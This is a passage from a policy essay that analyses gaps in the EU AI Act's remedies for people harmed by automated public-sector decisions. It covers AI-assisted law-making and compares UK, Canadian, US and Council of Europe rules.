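The Act is therefore strongest on records and monitoring and weakest on what happens to the person affected. It requires an agency to plan for complaints, but it doesn't set a deadline for answering them or require whoever answers to have the power to change the decision. Under the Act alone, the agency could explain the missing flight to the cleaner, record her complaint and still not pay her.

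Six months is also a short time. If an agency deleted its logs then, a parent who learned later that it had wrongly stopped her payments might find the evidence gone. The agency may keep logs longer if the system's purpose justifies it.

The Act also mentions redundancy in Article 15, but in the engineering sense of backup and fail-safe plans that make a system resilient to errors and faults. It does not require a second way of reaching the decision, such as the payroll check, that could give a different answer.

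### Do other laws fill the gaps?

In *Europe Is Looking To Water Down AI Protections. It Should Reinforce Them* (2026), Laura Lazaro Cabrera and Magdalena Maier of the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights organisation, object that the AI Act gives individuals little beyond a right to an explanation and a right to complain. Anyone may complain under Article 85, but the authority doesn't have to investigate or even reply. By contrast, someone who complains to a data protection authority under the GDPR can go to court if the authority doesn't report on the complaint within three months.

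The omission was deliberate. A recital to the AI Act states that EU and national law already provide effective remedies. The defence is reasonable in principle, since a claimant who has lost a benefit needs the benefit back, whether the mistake came from AI, a spreadsheet or an official. Separate remedies for AI could also lead to arguments about whether the software counted as AI. How well the defence works depends on the other laws:

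Data protection law gives people rights against organisations that use their data, including a right to compensation for financial and other harm. But compensation is due only if the agency has broken the GDPR, and a wrong decision can result from lawful use of accurate data. Lazaro Cabrera and Maier add that it can be hard to tell who is responsible when several organisations have built a system together.

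**Equality law** can shift the burden of proof. If a single parent presents enough evidence to suggest discrimination, the agency has to show that none occurred. She may still struggle to get that evidence from an opaque system, and she has to bear the cost and risk of a lawsuit.

**Consumer law** allows organisations to sue on behalf of a group, which would suit an error affecting thousands of people. But these actions are expensive and protect consumers against traders, so they will rarely help people whose benefits an agency has stopped.

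**Liability law** also has a gap. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have let people seek evidence before suing, but withdrew it in 2025. The revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, lets a court order a company to disclose evidence, but only once a case has begun. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not a lost benefit payment alone. It also requires a defect, so it fits software faults better than wrong decisions by a system working as designed.

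**Administrative law** is the strongest part of the defence. A claimant can usually appeal against a refusal without proving that the agency broke any rule about AI, and the appeal body can often replace the decision. That right would have been enough for the cleaner, but not for most people with Robodebt debts, who never reached a tribunal.

Article 86 could make these other remedies easier to use, because it covers decisions that an official makes with the help of AI as well as solely automated ones. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. A contribution to AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, warns that Article 86 may have limited practical effect alongside the GDPR's right to an explanation. But most benefit agencies involve an official in their decisions, and for their claimants Article 86 may be the clearest source of an explanation in EU law.

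Lazaro Cabrera and Maier would go further by shifting the burden of proof in cases involving AI and strengthening collective actions. Shifting the burden would help claimants most when the agency holds all the evidence. It would need an exception for facts that only the claimant knows, such as where her children slept last month.

### AI that helps to make laws

Nobody would have these rights against the tool that left the older deposit statute out of the housing bill. Rangone and Megale argue that AI used in law-making largely escapes the high-risk rules. Annex III has a heading for justice and "democratic processes", but the uses listed under it concern courts, elections and referendums, not drafting bills, grouping amendments or sorting consultation responses.

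The Act's other rules help only a little. The rules for general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, apply to the companies that supply them. A ministry that develops a model for its own use may be exempt, because the rules cover models supplied commercially. Users of AI must label AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The Act does not specify how careful the review must be, so a ministry that took editorial responsibility for an AI-drafted bill could publish it without a label once a lawyer had read it.

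The Commission can't easily close this gap. It can add uses to Annex III only within the existing areas, and Rangone and Megale doubt that drafting a law counts as a democratic process in the Act's sense. Adding a new area would require new legislation, and the omnibus did not change Annex III.

One proposal is to use voluntary codes of conduct, which the Act encourages for systems outside the high-risk category. A code could apply some of the high-risk requirements to law-making, include measurable goals, and extend the fundamental rights assessment to drafting tools. Commission guidelines could clarify which transparency duties apply. Governments could also pass binding national rules, and parliaments could adopt rules for themselves.

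Rangone and Megale prefer European codes because national rules would differ. That is a good reason when companies sell the same product in many countries, but it matters less for how a parliament writes its own bills. A voluntary code also relies on ministries to follow it, and they may be under pressure to draft quickly. A national rule requiring ministries to send parliament a record of their checks would be more reliable, and parliaments could learn from each other's versions.

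Adding law-making to Annex III would not be enough either, because Article 86 gives a right to an explanation only to a person who is subject to a decision, and a draft bill is not a decision about any individual tenant. Tenants who answer the housing consultation under their own names may be able to use the GDPR to see which themes the tool assigned to their responses. The women's refuge could not, because the GDPR protects only individuals.

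### The UK, Canada, the US and the Council of Europe

Other governments have made different choices about which tools to cover and when a person has to be involved:

| Instrument | Tools covered | What a public body has to do | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Software that makes significant decisions without "meaningful human involvement" | Tell people about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention | Statute |
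| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Federal systems that make administrative decisions or support them | Publish an impact assessment, explain decisions and tell people how to challenge them | Government policy |
| US memorandum M-25-21 (April 2025) | Federal AI that is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects | Test the AI, assess its impact, train overseers and offer human review and appeals where appropriate | Government policy |
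| Council of Europe convention on AI | AI that may affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law | Depends on national measures, which must provide effective remedies and enough information to contest decisions | Treaty, binding on countries that ratify it once enough have done so |

The UK's act would apply to a cleaner in Belfast. It replaced a rule like the EU's Article 22, which bans solely automated decisions with some exceptions, with one that generally permits them if the safeguards are in place. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. The act also states that a decision is solely automated unless human involvement in it is "meaningful". If an official approved a flag in 40 seconds without opening any other record, a court might well find that the agency made the decision by software alone and owed her the safeguards. The agency would not have had to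 keep paying her while she used them.

Canada's directive covers rule-based software as well as AI, so it would cover a scheme like Robodebt. It sorts systems into four levels by impact, and at the top two a person has to make the final decision. Outsiders can also examine the published assessment before anyone has complained. But the directive binds only federal bodies, and because it is an internal policy, a government can change it more easily than a statute.

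The US memorandum, from the White House budget office, requires agencies to stop using high-impact AI that doesn't meet the minimum practices, a stronger sanction than its status as a memorandum suggests. Agencies had a year to comply. Their chief AI officers can waive a requirement if it would increase risk overall or seriously impede critical work, so the memorandum's effect depends heavily on how often they grant waivers.

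The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with more members than the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. The convention leaves most details to each country, so it does not specify how long a benefits agency must keep a log or when it must restart a payment. It does apply to law-making, because countries must take measures to prevent AI from undermining democratic institutions and must protect people's fair access to public debate. A government could use these duties as the basis for a rule that ministries check what their consultation tools leave out.
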